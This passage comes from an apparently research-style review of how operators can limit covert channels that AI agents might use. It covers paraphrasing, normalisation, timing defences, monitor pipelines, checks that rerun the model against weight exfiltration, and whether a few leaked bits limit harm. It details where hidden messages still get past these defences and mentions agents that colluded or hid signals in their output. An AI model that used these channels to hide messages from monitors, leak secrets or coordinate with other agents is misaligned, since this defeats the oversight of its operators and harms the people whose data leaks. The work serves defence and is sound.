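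"Stopped" means that the receiver could not recover the whole message. One wrong bit was enough for a long token-choice message to count as stopped, but these messages don't seem to have survived even in part. When the paraphraser rewrote everything, the decoder returned 946 bits, of which 469 were correct, about as many as guessing would give. The synonym messages held only one to four bits each, so a receiver that guessed would have got some of them right. Only one survived, which suggests that the rewrites usually removed the coded words, leaving the decoder nothing to read.

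Dimgba and Williams also let the sender react to failure. They ran a four-round test on 48 of the answers, using the sensitive detector. One sender repeated its first method, and another switched between token choices and synonyms whenever a message failed. By the last round the switching sender delivered 19 bits in total and the other 10. However, the gain came from six of the 48 answers and was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Making the rewrites random, so that the sender could not predict them, brought no clear advantage either.

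The sender in this test could choose only from a fixed catalogue of encodings, which held just one usable synonym version for 28 of the 48 answers. An agent that could invent new encodings would have more options. The detector had also seen most of the same texts in training, which probably inflated its measured performance. The result that should carry over to larger models is that a rewriter can stop only the messages the detector sends to it. Tests on small models with a few hundred texts can't establish how many messages a good detector would send.

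### What rewriting costs

Rewriting can change facts. In the loan experiment, a model that compared summaries with their rewrites judged that light rewriting had damaged the content in 3% of cases and aggressive rewriting in 16%. One rewrite turned annual expenses into monthly ones without changing the figure, a twelvefold error. Another turned 12 years into "a decade and a half". The errors also biased the reader towards approval, because vague wording hid high spending and other warning signs. On 2,000 summaries without any hidden code, the reader's accuracy fell from 67% to 59% for applications it should have rejected and rose slightly for those it should have accepted.

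Estimates of how often this happens elsewhere depend on who is checking. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), two AI auditors compared complaints with versions that a language model had rewritten in the style of various personas. One auditor found a material change of fact in 3.3% of the rewrites and the other in 11.7%, but they agreed on only 1.8%. Rewrites meant to standardise the text changed facts less often, which is encouraging because a defender would want to standardise it. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports that human annotators also often disagree about whether a rewrite preserves the meaning.

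Numbers are easier to check. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) examined 91,953 rewrites of abstracts by 23 versions of language models. For every version, at least half the rewrites kept every number in the original, though up to half could have lost one. An operator could have a program reject any rewrite that altered a number, but this would also preserve any message hidden in the digits, because they would reach the receiver exactly as the sender wrote them.

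A paraphraser sometimes corrects a wrong number. In an example from Roger and Greenblatt, a model answering a question about drawing two cards multiplied 1/52 by 1/4 and got 1/20. The paraphraser corrected the product to 1/208, though the right answer to the question was 1/52. The correction removes anything the mistake might have encoded, but it also hides the model's error from anyone who reads only the paraphrase. An operator who judges an agent's competence from its text should keep the originals.

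A language model asked to make small changes may make large ones. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), a model told to make minimal edits to essays still shifted their measured meaning considerably, and in much the same direction, while human revisers made smaller and more varied changes. A shift common to all texts serves a defender poorly because it alters what the writers meant without necessarily erasing the differences between texts that could carry a message.

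Paraphrasing also takes time and money. Roger and Greenblatt estimated in October 2023 that having GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase GPT-4 would add only 5% to the price but 50% to the waiting time, because the cheaper model was only twice as fast. The figures are long out of date, but the added expense and delay still depend on the paraphraser's price and speed relative to the agent's. A person waiting for one answer may not mind the delay, but it is more serious for agents that exchange hundreds of messages, because each message must be rewritten before the next agent can act on it.

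Hidden reasoning is even harder to paraphrase, because the paraphraser has to rewrite each passage before the model continues from it. In an exploratory test, Anthropic found that asking the model to divide its thoughts into blocks, with no paraphrasing, reduced its accuracy on mathematics problems by 7%. Anthropic also expected that reading its own reasoning in a different style would distract a model. This is partly why it trained a new model on the paraphrases instead of rewriting the reasoning as the model produced it.

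### A commit message and the code it describes

Some text loses its value when the wording changes. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a large prime number for a cryptographic program. A weak paraphraser may be unable to produce another prime to replace it, even if it identifies the number as a possible hidden message. Roger and Greenblatt also list law among the fields where paraphrasing should do little harm, because the value lies in the ideas. This may hold for advice about a contract but not for the contract itself, where changing "shall" to "may" can remove an obligation.

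An agent that maintains software writes both code and prose. Its commit message is ordinary prose, so a paraphraser can easily remove the roughly 3 bits that the wording might carry. The paraphraser can also discard the message and write a new one from the code, in which case the new message can contain no information that isn't in the code. A slightly wrong message may confuse a colleague, but it won't stop the program from running.

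An agent can hide more data in code than in a commit message, and code is harder to paraphrase safely, so paraphrasing only the message leaves the larger channel open. Five functions that don't depend on one another can appear in any of 120 orders, which is enough to encode 6.9 bits, and the agent also chooses the names, the structure and constants such as the delay before a retry. A paraphraser has to preserve what the program does, which may require understanding the entire project. Swapping two steps might be harmless, or it might make the program read a file before saving it. Tests catch some of these mistakes, but a paraphraser that has to be less capable than the agent in order to be trusted will struggle to find the rest.

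Roger and Greenblatt suggest limiting the agent's choices before it writes anything. An evaluator could penalise code that departs from a strict house style, a prime number that doesn't come from a common cryptographic library, or an unusual example where a textbook one would do. This leaves fewer choices for a paraphraser to overwrite, although a project may sometimes need the unusual option.

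## Normalising traffic, files and timing

If several versions of a message would do the same job, normalisation converts whichever one the agent produced into a single standard version before it is sent. Like paraphrasing, this needs no detector, but it requires only the rules of the format and doesn't depend on interpreting the text, as paraphrasing does.

### Wardens on a network

Network engineers applied the idea to internet traffic first. Every packet a computer sends begins with a header, whose fields tell other machines where the packet is going and how to handle it. Some fields can take many values without affecting delivery, so a sender can hide bits in them. Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, built an active warden into a firewall to rewrite such fields as packets passed through. They knew of no earlier published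 warden that could stop steganography in transit, although researchers had discussed such wardens for nearly two decades.

Fisk and colleagues also introduced a measure called minimal requisite fidelity, the degree of accuracy that users will still accept but that destroys a hidden message. For a picture, this depends on what people can see, so the warden has to judge it. For a header, a published standard defines what each field does, so the warden can work out which values are equivalent. They argue that a warden can therefore be highly confident of eliminating certain channels completely. Adding noise, a common defence for pictures, could break a header, since one wrong digit in an address sends the packet to the wrong machine.

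Some fields have to vary even though their exact value means nothing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives the example of the port number a computer picks when it opens a connection, which tells the other side where to send replies. At 1,000 connections a second, a sender choosing between just two ports could leak about 10 megabytes a day. The warden can't set every such field to zero, because certain other header values must be unpredictable. An attacker who could guess them might hijack the connection. The warden instead replaces each number the sender chose with a random one and keeps a table for translating the replies.

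Rewriting traffic can slow a network. *NetWarden* (Xing, Kang and Chen, 2020) states that every existing defence against covert channels reduced performance, and that this discouraged people from using them on fast networks. Its own defence runs on programmable network switches and temporarily speeds up the affected connections to make up for the delays it adds. In the paper's evaluation, it mitigated both timing and storage channels "with little performance disturbance".

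A warden can normalise only the fields its designers thought of. Litzinger, Keller and Caviglione (2025), in *Optimization of Warden Network Functions for Mitigating Network Covert Channels*, observe that each countermeasure is closely tied to one way of hiding data, which makes a general defence hard to design. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) warns of channels that adjust automatically to get past new filters. Normalising only suspicious traffic could save effort, but it has the same weakness as paraphrasing only suspicious text. Li and Song (2026), in *Evaluating and mitigating network covert channels in diverse traffic contexts*, found that existing detectors were unreliable across different applications and kinds of traffic, and that some often flagged innocent connections.

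### What each method removes

Variations in characters and spacing usually don't affect what an agent's message means to its reader. A program can convert text to one standard character set, delete invisible characters and reduce every run of spaces to a single space without an English reader noticing. But collapsing spaces would break Python code, because Python uses the spaces at the start of a line to determine which instructions belong together.

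Sorting fields is safe when their order has no meaning in the format. Sorting eight such fields removes all 15.3 bits that a sender could hide in their order. But a program can't sort the steps of a repair or a list of suppliers ranked by quality, because the order is part of the content.

Free text needs a stronger measure. A fixed template replaces it with a choice from a short list, such as four possible statuses for an order. The agent can then hide nothing in the wording and at most two bits in the choice of status, or less if the facts determine the status. But it also can't report a problem that the template's designer did not foresee.

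Padding adds filler to messages until they are all the same size, so an outsider watching encrypted traffic learns nothing from their length. The recipient can still remove the filler and measure the original length. The operator's system has to generate the filler, because an agent that chose it could hide data in it. Padding every message to the size of the longest wastes bandwidth, so an operator may prefer several standard sizes, but an agent that can choose among four sizes can still send two bits per message. *NetShaper*, a system that controls packet sizes and timing, lets operators choose how much extra bandwidth and delay to accept for more privacy.

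A volume limit reduces how often the agent can make each choice, without removing any choices. It helps against all carriers, including unidentified ones, but slows legitimate work in the same proportion.

A bit budget limits suspicious content instead of total volume. Metere gives each destination an allowance of suspected bits that refills at a steady rate, and a scanner deducts its estimate of how much each message could hide. For example, it deducts 6 bits per character for base64, a common way of writing computer data as text. If the allowance is 200 bits and refills at 10 bits an hour, a 30-character block uses 180 bits, and a second one must wait 16 hours. However, the scanner can deduct bits only for content it detects, so a message hidden in ordinary wording may use almost none of the allowance. A sender with several cooperating destinations can also send more hidden data, because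 each destination has its own allowance.

### Random delay or a fixed schedule

The two common defences against timing channels differ in how much of the signal they let through. Suppose an agent signals one bit per message by sending each message either on the hour or a minute later. The monitor then delays each message by a random time chosen uniformly between zero and D minutes.

If the maximum delay D is 10 minutes, a message that arrives in the first minute must have left on the hour, and one that arrives more than ten minutes past must have left a minute late. Any arrival time in between is equally likely in both cases, so the receiver learns nothing from it. The chance of an informative arrival is 1/D, so the capacity is 1/D bits per message, or 0.1 bits here. A longer maximum delay lowers the capacity but never brings it to zero. As with network noise, the agent can get the full bit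 back by spacing its send times further apart, in this case ten minutes apart.

If the monitor releases messages on a fixed schedule, such as exactly one every ten minutes, the departure times are the same whatever the agent does, so they carry no information. Rounding each departure to the next point on a time grid is not enough, because the agent can still influence which point its message gets. When Metere tested rounding, about a fifth of the timing channel's capacity remained.

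Metere's strongest setting brought the measured capacity to zero, but only against a sender that was always ready with the next message. The rule keeps messages at least one interval apart but does not require one in every interval, so a slower agent could leave some intervals empty, and a receiver would see the gaps. To prevent this, the monitor has to send filler traffic when the agent sends nothing. Metere's design includes this feature, but it is off by default. Filler that looks real from outside will fool someone who sees only encrypted traffic, but a recipient who can recognise it still learns that the agent was silent.

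### One agent's day

Suppose an agent sends a customer updates about an order, and someone at the customer's end knows the code it uses to hide data in them. The agent may send one update in each of 20 half-hour periods a day. Each update has 20 places where the agent can choose between two versions that look the same (20 bits), eight fields that can go in any order (15.3 bits), and a note with ten free choices between two words (10 bits). The agent also attaches an extract of any of 16 lengths from a log that another program writes (4 bits), and it chooses among four send times (2 bits). Together, these choices can carry 51.3 bits per update.

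The agent can also send nothing, so if it has N distinguishable updates to choose from, the capacity of a period is log₂(N + 1) bits. The option of silence adds almost nothing when N is huge, but it adds a whole bit when only one update is possible. The table applies the defences one after another.

| Defence added | Bits left per period | Bits left per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 1,026 |
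| One character set and standard spacing | 31.3 | 626 |
| Fields in alphabetical order | 16.0 | 320 |
| A template with a list of statuses in place of the note | 7.0 | 140 |
| A log extract of one fixed length | 3.2 | 63 |
| Release only at the end of each period | 1.6 | 32 |
| An update in every period, whatever the agent does | 1.0 | 20 |
| Five periods a day instead of 20 | 1.0 | 5 |

The template leaves one free bit, because an order running slightly late could fairly be called either "on schedule" or "at risk". To keep the agent from signalling through silence, the system repeats the last status whenever the agent sends nothing, so the customer never sees a gap.

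Without any of the defences, the agent could send a 256-bit key in five updates, but with all of them in place it would need 52 days. The first two defences remove more than two-thirds of the capacity, and the customer loses nothing. The later ones remove fewer bits and make the updates less useful to the customer. The template leaves no room to explain a delay, the release rule can hold back urgent news for half an hour, and the volume limit blocks most updates.

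An operator could remove the last free bit by having a program calculate the status from tracking data, much as Lampson's customer calculated the bill. If the agent still decided whether to send each update, it could signal one bit per period, or 20 bits a day with the original 20 periods. If the system sent every calculated update on schedule, the agent would have no choices left in which to hide information, but an ordinary program could then send the updates without it.

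### A monitor for everything an agent sends

Metere's monitor, described in May 2026, combines most of these defences. He tested the reference implementation, which is made by his own company, Enclawed.

Text passes through the stages in a fixed order. The first normalises characters, spacing and the order of fields. The next three search for passwords and other marked secrets, estimate how much data the message could hide, and check for repeated messages that differ only cosmetically. Later stages remove meaningless variation in spacing and punctuation, and replace synonyms, contractions and passive constructions with standard forms. Instead of using fixed replacement rules, the operator can have a language model rephrase the whole message. The last stages add random delays, limit rate and volume, and release messages on a schedule. Filler traffic, the tenth technique, is a separate service.

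Each stage can pass, rewrite, delay or block a message. If an active stage crashes, the monitor blocks the message. If the language model is unavailable, however, the message goes out without rephrasing. This keeps the agent working, but it can remove the strongest defence against information hidden in wording when the system is under strain.

Metere measures what gets through by its mutual information with what was hidden. If X is a random hidden bit and Y the bit that a decoder recovers after the monitor has acted, this is

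I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum runs over the four combinations of the two bits. It is 1 when Y always reveals X, and 0 when the two are unrelated. His correction for sample size subtracts 1/(2N ln 2) for two-valued bits, where N is the number of bits tested, which comes to about 0.0007 bits for a thousand. He counts any negative result as zero.

When an operator first installs the monitor, only the harmless normalisation and the check for passwords act on messages. The other text stages record what they would have done. With this setting, the monitor completely closed the channels that used invisible characters, look-alike letters, text-direction marks and the order of fields. It flagged every channel that used extra spaces, punctuation, synonyms or blocks of encoded data, but removed nothing from them. With all the stages active, every text channel had a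 measured capacity of zero. Each of these results comes from only 20 trials.

Metere tested 15 encoders for text, images and sound, and reports zero residual capacity for 14. The exception hides data in the overall brightness of each image. The monitor can't remove that channel without making dark and bright pictures look equally grey, so it rounds the brightness to one of eight levels, which leaves up to 3 bits per image. Rounding to two levels leaves 1 bit. A sender that needed only one bit per image got its message through at both settings.

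A result of zero means only that a particular decoder recovered nothing from a particular encoding. In the image tests, when Metere reduced each colour from 256 levels to 128, a decoder that looked for the smallest possible changes did no better than guessing, but one that looked for changes twice as large recovered every bit. At 64 levels, his default, both failed. He acknowledges that even larger changes would survive, but he went no further because coarser colours begin to be visible. An image with a million pixels might therefore still carry something like a million bits, although a careful viewer might notice the changes.

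He also claims to have closed the channel that uses the order of several images, by sorting them on a number computed from their contents. Sorting discards the order the agent chose, but the agent may still have some control over the contents, and so over the sorted order. A random order chosen by the monitor would be safer.

The tests also don't show how much honest work the monitor would disrupt. A blocked message counts as a success because the decoder receives an empty text, so a monitor that blocked everything would score 100%. Metere recognises that long blocks of code, formatted tables and attached data could trigger the stricter stages, so he advises operators to record an agent's normal traffic before switching those stages on. However, he doesn't report how many ordinary messages the full setting would alter or stop, which an operator would need to know before relying on it.

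### What two other designs leave open

Two designs from June 2026 would leave some channels open, as their designers acknowledge. Zhao and colleagues propose AgenticOS, an operating system for agents. An agent declares in advance which documents, sites and tools it needs. It can then act on the outside world only through structured requests, such as one to send a message, and never controls a network connection directly. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for a data centre full of AI chips. It is meant to let an inspector check that the operator is keeping to an international agreement, so the suspected sender is the operator and not an agent.

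The gateway sits on every link between the data centre and the outside world. It rewrites headers, releases packets on a fixed schedule and gives the inspector hashes, which are short fingerprints of the contents that reveal nothing readable. The inspector can later demand the original data behind any hash. The operator and the inspector distrust each other, and whoever chose the random numbers that go into the headers could hide a message there, so neither may choose them alone. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

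| What the sender can still vary | AgenticOS | Data-centre gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and order | Intervals between requests, which the system groups into fixed windows | The opening and closing of connections, once each connection sends a fixed number of packets in a fixed order |
| Size | Length of acceptable outputs, which the system pads to fixed blocks | Packets per window, up to about 19 bits every 10 milliseconds before the gateway fixes the number |
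| Silence | Whether to make a request at all | Faked failures, about 1,000 bits a day |
| Content | Choice among valid summaries, phrasings and orders, which templates can restrict | Choice of tokens in model outputs, about 40 million bits a second |

Zhao and colleagues rely on fixed windows, padding, templates and rate limits to keep the remaining channels slow. Estimates by Cankaya and colleagues suggest that this may work for data leaked by cutting answers short, but not for data hidden in the text. They assume 200,000 chips with about 96 hardware failures a day. If the operator fakes a failure partway through an 8,000-token answer, the stopping point can carry 13 bits, which gives roughly 1,000 bits a day. The same chips could generate 400 million tokens a second, which even at 0.1 hidden bits per token would be enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days.

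This is a worst case in which the data centre runs at full capacity and the attacker controls every answer. At the same rate, a single agent that writes 10,000 tokens a day could hide about 1,000 bits a day. Neither team has tested its complete design. The gateway also does not restrict hidden messages going into the data centre, because users can write whatever they like in their prompts.

### Running the model again

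The figure of 0.1 bits per token already assumes a strong defence, in which the defender runs the model again and compares the tokens. The software is designed to choose tokens at random, but it computes its random numbers from a starting number called a seed. A second run with the same model, prompt, settings and seed should therefore produce the same tokens, and a different token in the original answer may mean that somebody tampered with it.

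In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) describe a check against an attacker who has taken over the servers that run a company's model and wants to smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up the model, inside ordinary answers. A secure log records every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server then picks some of the answers at random and reruns the model to check them.

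The trusted server can check a logged answer by feeding all of it through the model at once, instead of generating it again token by token. This gives the probabilities at every position, which the server uses to work out which token the seed should have selected. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that hardware does this three to five times as efficiently as it generates new text. The server can also check only a small share of the traffic, provided the attacker can't predict which answers it will pick. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are in total.

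Two honest runs don't always agree, however. Computers round their results, so the total can change slightly when a busy server adds the same numbers in a different order. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks. The checker therefore has to accept any token that an honest run might plausibly have produced, though in the experiments of Rinberg and colleagues the next token was uncertain at only about 2% of positions. If the checker would accept k tokens at some position, an attacker can hide at most log₂ k bits there. The sum of these limits over all positions is the most the attacker can hide, whatever the encoding.

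Rinberg and colleagues prove three limits on how much hidden data an answer can carry. The general limit depends on how many complete answers the checker would accept. The other two apply when the receiver does not know the seed. Suppose 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow only one. If the attacker has little time to search for favourable answers, the limit is just over 0.02 bits per token, or about 4 bits in a 200-token comment.

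The third limit applies to an attacker who must commit to each token before learning the randomness for the next. It should be stricter, but with the same figures the published formula gives 0.86 bits per token. The formula appears to count every token the attacker can't control as wrong. With two possible tokens, half of these would be right by chance, and correcting for this lowers the limit to about 0.0003 bits.

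The measurements come from four open-weight models, which answered 500 prompts with up to 500 tokens each. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the checker left less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum capacity for hidden data. A free choice among the model's 151,936 tokens would carry about 17 bits, so the remaining capacity is slightly under 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a 200-token comment could hide about 17 bits, and a 256-bit key would need about 3,000 tokens.

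Rinberg and colleagues describe this as slowing an attacker down at least 200-fold. They are comparing it with an attacker who sends arbitrary tokens, and the resulting gibberish would alarm almost any monitor. The figure is a poor guide to what the check adds against a sender who already keeps to natural text, which leaves much less room for hidden data. The slowdown is about 17-fold compared with the 1.5 bits per token used in earlier examples, and only about twofold compared with the 0.17 bits that Bai and colleagues measured on a small model. The real slowdown is probably greater than these two estimates, because the limit allows for a perfect attacker and actual schemes carry less.

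The false-positive rate is unclear because the paper's abstract puts it below 1 in 100, while its list of contributions gives 1 in 10,000, the figure that Cankaya and colleagues use. If the rate applies to each token, as the design suggests, an honest 500-token answer would almost certainly contain a false alarm at 1 in 100. At 1 in 10,000, about 5% of such answers would contain one. The first version of the score also gave the worst possible rating to roughly 0.1% of correct tokens on the largest model, so Rinberg and colleagues added a second test based on how highly the model ranked the token. They leave the operator to decide how many suspicious tokens, from which users or machines, should trigger an investigation.

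Engineers may be able to reduce the remaining freedom. Cankaya and colleagues note that DeepSeek has released software that makes a model's calculations exactly repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that when several tokens are plausible, the server could choose by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. This works the same way as sorting the fields of a record.

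The check works only if the log is accurate, the checking server is uncompromised and data has no other way out, such as through timing. It also confirms only that the model produced the text, so it is a good defence against the perfectly secure schemes described earlier, which need control of the software that draws the tokens. But an agent can also signal through the text the model tends to write, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in its security updates. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme offers no protection when the leak is the model's intended behaviour. A correct second run would then reproduce the hidden message along with the rest of the text.

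## Whether a low-capacity channel means little harm

Most of the defences described so far still let a few bits through. Operators tend to accept this because they reason that they can at least slow a channel they can't close, and that a slow leak does little damage. Companies already protect model weights this way. When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are so large that a thief would have to move an unusual amount of data, which the company could notice and block. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* had argued for such limits in 2024, and guessed there was a 25% chance that they could cheaply prevent any theft short of a physical break-in. The same post notes that the things people more often want to protect, such as source code or a dissident's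 emails, are far smaller than weights.

### Three secrets at one rate

Roger and Greenblatt's paraphraser let through about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Suppose an agent leaks at that rate and writes 50 kilobytes a day, roughly 8,000 words, spread evenly over 24 hours. The last column shows what happens if a further defence cuts the rate a hundredfold.

| Secret | Size | Text needed | Time needed | Time at a hundredth of the rate |
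|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no fact | 1 bit | A third of a kilobyte | 10 minutes | 16 hours |
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 85 kilobytes | 1.7 days | 171 days |
| The weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 2.7 petabytes | 146 million years | 15 billion years |

For model weights, low capacity does mean little harm, by a very wide margin. A large service writes far more than one agent does, but slowing the leak helps there too. Rinberg and colleagues consider a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in that time. They estimate that rerunning the model to check its answers would make the theft take more than 200 days. A model that takes months or years to steal may no longer be worth having by the end.

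The key is safe only if somebody replaces it before all of it has leaked. Changing keys every month would defeat the slower leak but not the faster one. The yes-or-no fact gets out within a day either way. The order-tracking agent that needed 52 days to leak a key could have leaked one such fact in its first update.

Measurements of real models support this. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) improved the rerunning check by adding up weak evidence across many answers. Some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token still raised no alarm within 250 answers. They conclude that such rates may be slow enough to protect the weights but not small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte takes about 270 trillion tokens and leaking a key takes about 8,500.

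### The strategic confinement argument

In his note of June 2026, Schroeder de Witt returns to Lampson's example of the bill, but assumes that the customer can no longer use her best remedy, which is to calculate the bill herself or check it exactly. She can only tell whether the amount looks plausible. Her one remaining guarantee is a cap on leaked bits, equal to the capacity of one bill times the number of bills. He argues from four premises that this cap need not limit the harm to her.

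Some capacity remains. An operator can reduce it, but getting to zero would make the system useless.

When AI agents use a covert channel, both the sender and the receiver can reason. Schroeder de Witt calls such parties strategic. He says a strategic party can work out which part of a customer's file would hurt the customer most if leaked, whereas an ordinary program has no reason to leak one part rather than another.

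The sender and receiver can both tell which single fact matters most without discussing it, much as two agents can settle on the same focal point, and this uses none of the channel's capacity. For example, if a service and its owner both expect the signal to be about the customer's credit, the bill only has to encode the answer.

Leaking a single fact about a person can do great damage. Examples include whether they are likely to default on a loan, have a particular diagnosis or belong to a protected category.

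Suppose a customer's file contains a million bits and the channel can leak only ten. By the usual measure, 99.999% of the file stays secret. But if one of the ten bits reveals to her lender that she is about to default, the secrecy of the rest hardly matters. The ten-bit limit is still correct, but it doesn't imply, as people tend to assume, that the leak does little harm.

Shared knowledge saves bits in any communication. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured how large the saving can be between two models. Claude Haiku, a small model, attempted a problem and asked ten yes-or-no questions about its own attempt. The stronger Claude Opus answered them, and Haiku revised its solution. A receiver with the same copy of Haiku can regenerate the questions, so only the ten answers have to be sent. They take up less than 0.4% of the size of a full solution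 from Opus.

Haiku then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had got wrong and a stronger model had got right, depending on the test. The top figure comes from only 12 problems, and Haiku could make most of the improvement without Opus's answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, Haiku corrected 23% of its failures with Opus's answers and 19% when it answered its own questions. On a much harder exam, the figures were 8% and 6.5%. Opus could also see the correct solution while answering. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ten bits can transfer much knowledge, but it fits the narrower claim that a few bits can be enough when the receiver already has nearly everything it needs.

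Schroeder de Witt grants that his mechanism is a kind of compression. He is concerned that the agents choose what information to keep based on its consequences, so the few bits that get through are the ones that do the most harm.

### When a limit on bits does limit harm

Low capacity does imply little harm if any one of three conditions holds: the sender is not strategic, the two parties have too little shared understanding to pick out the harmful fact, or the residual capacity is smaller than the entropy of that fact. Schroeder de Witt notes that ordinary capacity reduction often meets the third condition when the harm is spread over many bits, as with model weights.

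The entropy condition can be hard to meet for a single fact, because the fact may have very little entropy. If one patient in 100 has a certain disease, the entropy of whether a given patient has it is only 0.08 bits. The relevant capacity is also the total over the whole period in which leaking the fact could do harm, and a patient may want to hide a diagnosis for life.

Even a channel that meets the condition can do harm. A fact that is equally likely to be true or false has an entropy of one bit. If the channel carries half a bit about it, the receiver can be right 89% of the time, and 0.08 bits are enough to be right two-thirds of the time. The stricter test that Schroeder de Witt uses elsewhere in the note is the one to rely on. It requires the channel to carry almost no information about the fact, which Schroeder de Witt says means removing the channel if the sender is strategic.

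The condition about the sender is also less reliable than he suggests. An honest program has no reason to prefer a credit score to any other part of the file, but someone who writes a malicious program can tell it exactly what to leak. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, already assumed that an attacker had planted the program, and warned that capacity is a poor measure of security when the message is short and very sensitive. Similarly, *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak can compromise from those that only a sustained leak can. With a reasoning agent, nobody has to choose the fact in advance, because the agent can read a file that its developer has never seen and find the damaging line itself.

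### Noise and short messages

Capacity describes what a channel can carry over a long run, so it can overstate or understate how well the channel carries a short message. Low capacity therefore doesn't guarantee that noise will make a single bit useless, as an operator who accepts some remaining capacity might hope.

Moskowitz and Kang give an example of a channel whose capacity makes it look too safe. The first bit takes one unit of time to send, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. The long-run rate therefore falls towards zero, so the capacity is zero, yet the sender can get four bits through without error in 15 units of time. They propose judging a channel by a "small message criterion", which sets how long a message the operator will tolerate leaking, in how much time and with what accuracy.

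Capacity can also make a noisy channel look more dangerous than it is. If each signal arrives wrong 45% of the time, the capacity is about 0.007 bits per signal, which suggests that one bit needs roughly 140 signals. But a receiver who goes by the majority of 140 signals will be right only about 88% of the time. Being right 99% of the time takes about 540 signals, or nearly four weeks at 20 signals a day. That delay is long enough to prevent harm if the fact becomes public next week, but not if it stays damaging for years.

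Adding noise also hinders honest users. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database in which every user must approve each update. One user signals to another by vetoing or approving, and the system blurs the signal by adding random vetoes. By their formulas, if there are 15 users and each vetoes 10% of the time, the sender's approval gets past the other users only 25% of the time. But even with no spy in the system, an honest user needs about five attempts for every update. The receiver can also keep trying, because one successful update proves that the sender is not vetoing. If the sender is approving, ten attempts will reveal it about 95% of the time.

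### What one bit can be worth

A mathematical result limits how much any signal can help an attacker, and at first sight it contradicts the note. Researchers who study information leakage describe an attacker by a gain function, which gives the payoff of each action for each possible secret. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) defines the leakage of a channel as

log₂ (best expected gain with the channel / best expected gain without it).

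Multiplicative leakage can't exceed the channel's min-capacity, whatever the secret and the gain function. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues call this the Miracle Theorem in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*. A noiseless choice between two signals has a min-capacity of one bit, so it can at most double the attacker's expected gain. This is because an attacker who never sees the signal can guess it by tossing a coin, act on the guess, and be right half the time.

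The theorem covers every gain function, including one that rewards only the most damaging fact, so a sender cannot get around it by choosing which fact to leak. But it limits only the ratio between the attacker's expected gain with the leak and without it, so the absolute harm depends on how well the attacker could do without help. The chance of guessing a 256-bit key is so small that it is still negligible when doubled. But if two companies are bidding for a contract and an investor will make a million dollars by backing the winner, guessing is worth 500,000 dollars on average, and one leaked bit identifying the winner adds another 500,000.

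The theorem also assumes that a wrong guess carries no penalty. If the investor would lose a million dollars by backing the wrong company, guessing earns nothing on average, and a cautious person would not invest. With the leaked bit, the investor makes a million every time, so the factor-of-two limit does not hold. The theorem therefore confirms the usual inference from low capacity to little harm for long random secrets, where Schroeder de Witt already accepts it, but not for yes-or-no facts.

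### Who else knows which fact matters

The note argues for its claim but doesn't test it experimentally. It assumes that agents can pick out the same fact. Schroeder de Witt claims only that this is plausible, citing studies in which language models converge on shared conventions. The security games with GPT-5.6 Sol come closest to a test, but the researchers had chosen the secret, so the games don't show whether two agents would find the same damaging line in a long file. This doubt matters less when a person causes the leak by planting instructions, because that person can specify what to send.

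If the sender and the receiver can both see which fact matters most, a competent defender can probably see it too, and can keep it from the sender without having to detect hidden messages. This defense fails when the agent needs the fact for its work, as a medical assistant needs the diagnosis, or when the two agents have learned to care about something that looks trivial to everyone else.

Schroeder de Witt disputes that better monitors will keep pace with better agents. In his view, a more capable defender mostly gets better at interpreting messages, probing agents and reducing capacity. Agents can respond by obscuring their messages, authenticating each other so that an investigator can't pose as an accomplice, and using any remaining capacity to send the most harmful fact. Developers are also trying to improve the skills that help agents do this, such as planning and writing software.

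He is probably right about capacity reduction, for the reasons above. His case against interpretation and probing is weaker. The decoder that Dineen and colleagues built read messages almost as well as the receiver did, and at least one agent in the Hugging Face attack trusted a signed message without checking the signature. Agents may become more careful, but the note does not establish that they will improve faster than the people and programs watching them.

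### Limiting what the receiver can do

A leaked fact does harm only when somebody acts on it. Schroeder de Witt concludes that a security argument has to cover what could pass between the agents, what they could still achieve together, and how bad the worst of it would be. He also suggests controlling what agents know in common, which is less familiar than limiting their actions, and admits that it is unclear how to do this.

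Suppose one agent knows whether a company is about to recall a product, and another agent, which is not supposed to know, trades the company's shares. News of a recall would cut the share price by 20%. If the trading agent can sell ten million dollars' worth of shares beforehand, one leaked bit is worth two million dollars. If it needs a person's approval to sell more than 50,000 dollars' worth a day, and the news comes out after three days, it can sell 150,000 dollars' worth without approval and avoid a loss of 30,000 dollars. More leaked bits or better hiding would not increase that amount. However, the limit also delays honest trades above it, and the person who approves trades may know nothing about the recall and so may not recognize a sale based on the leak.

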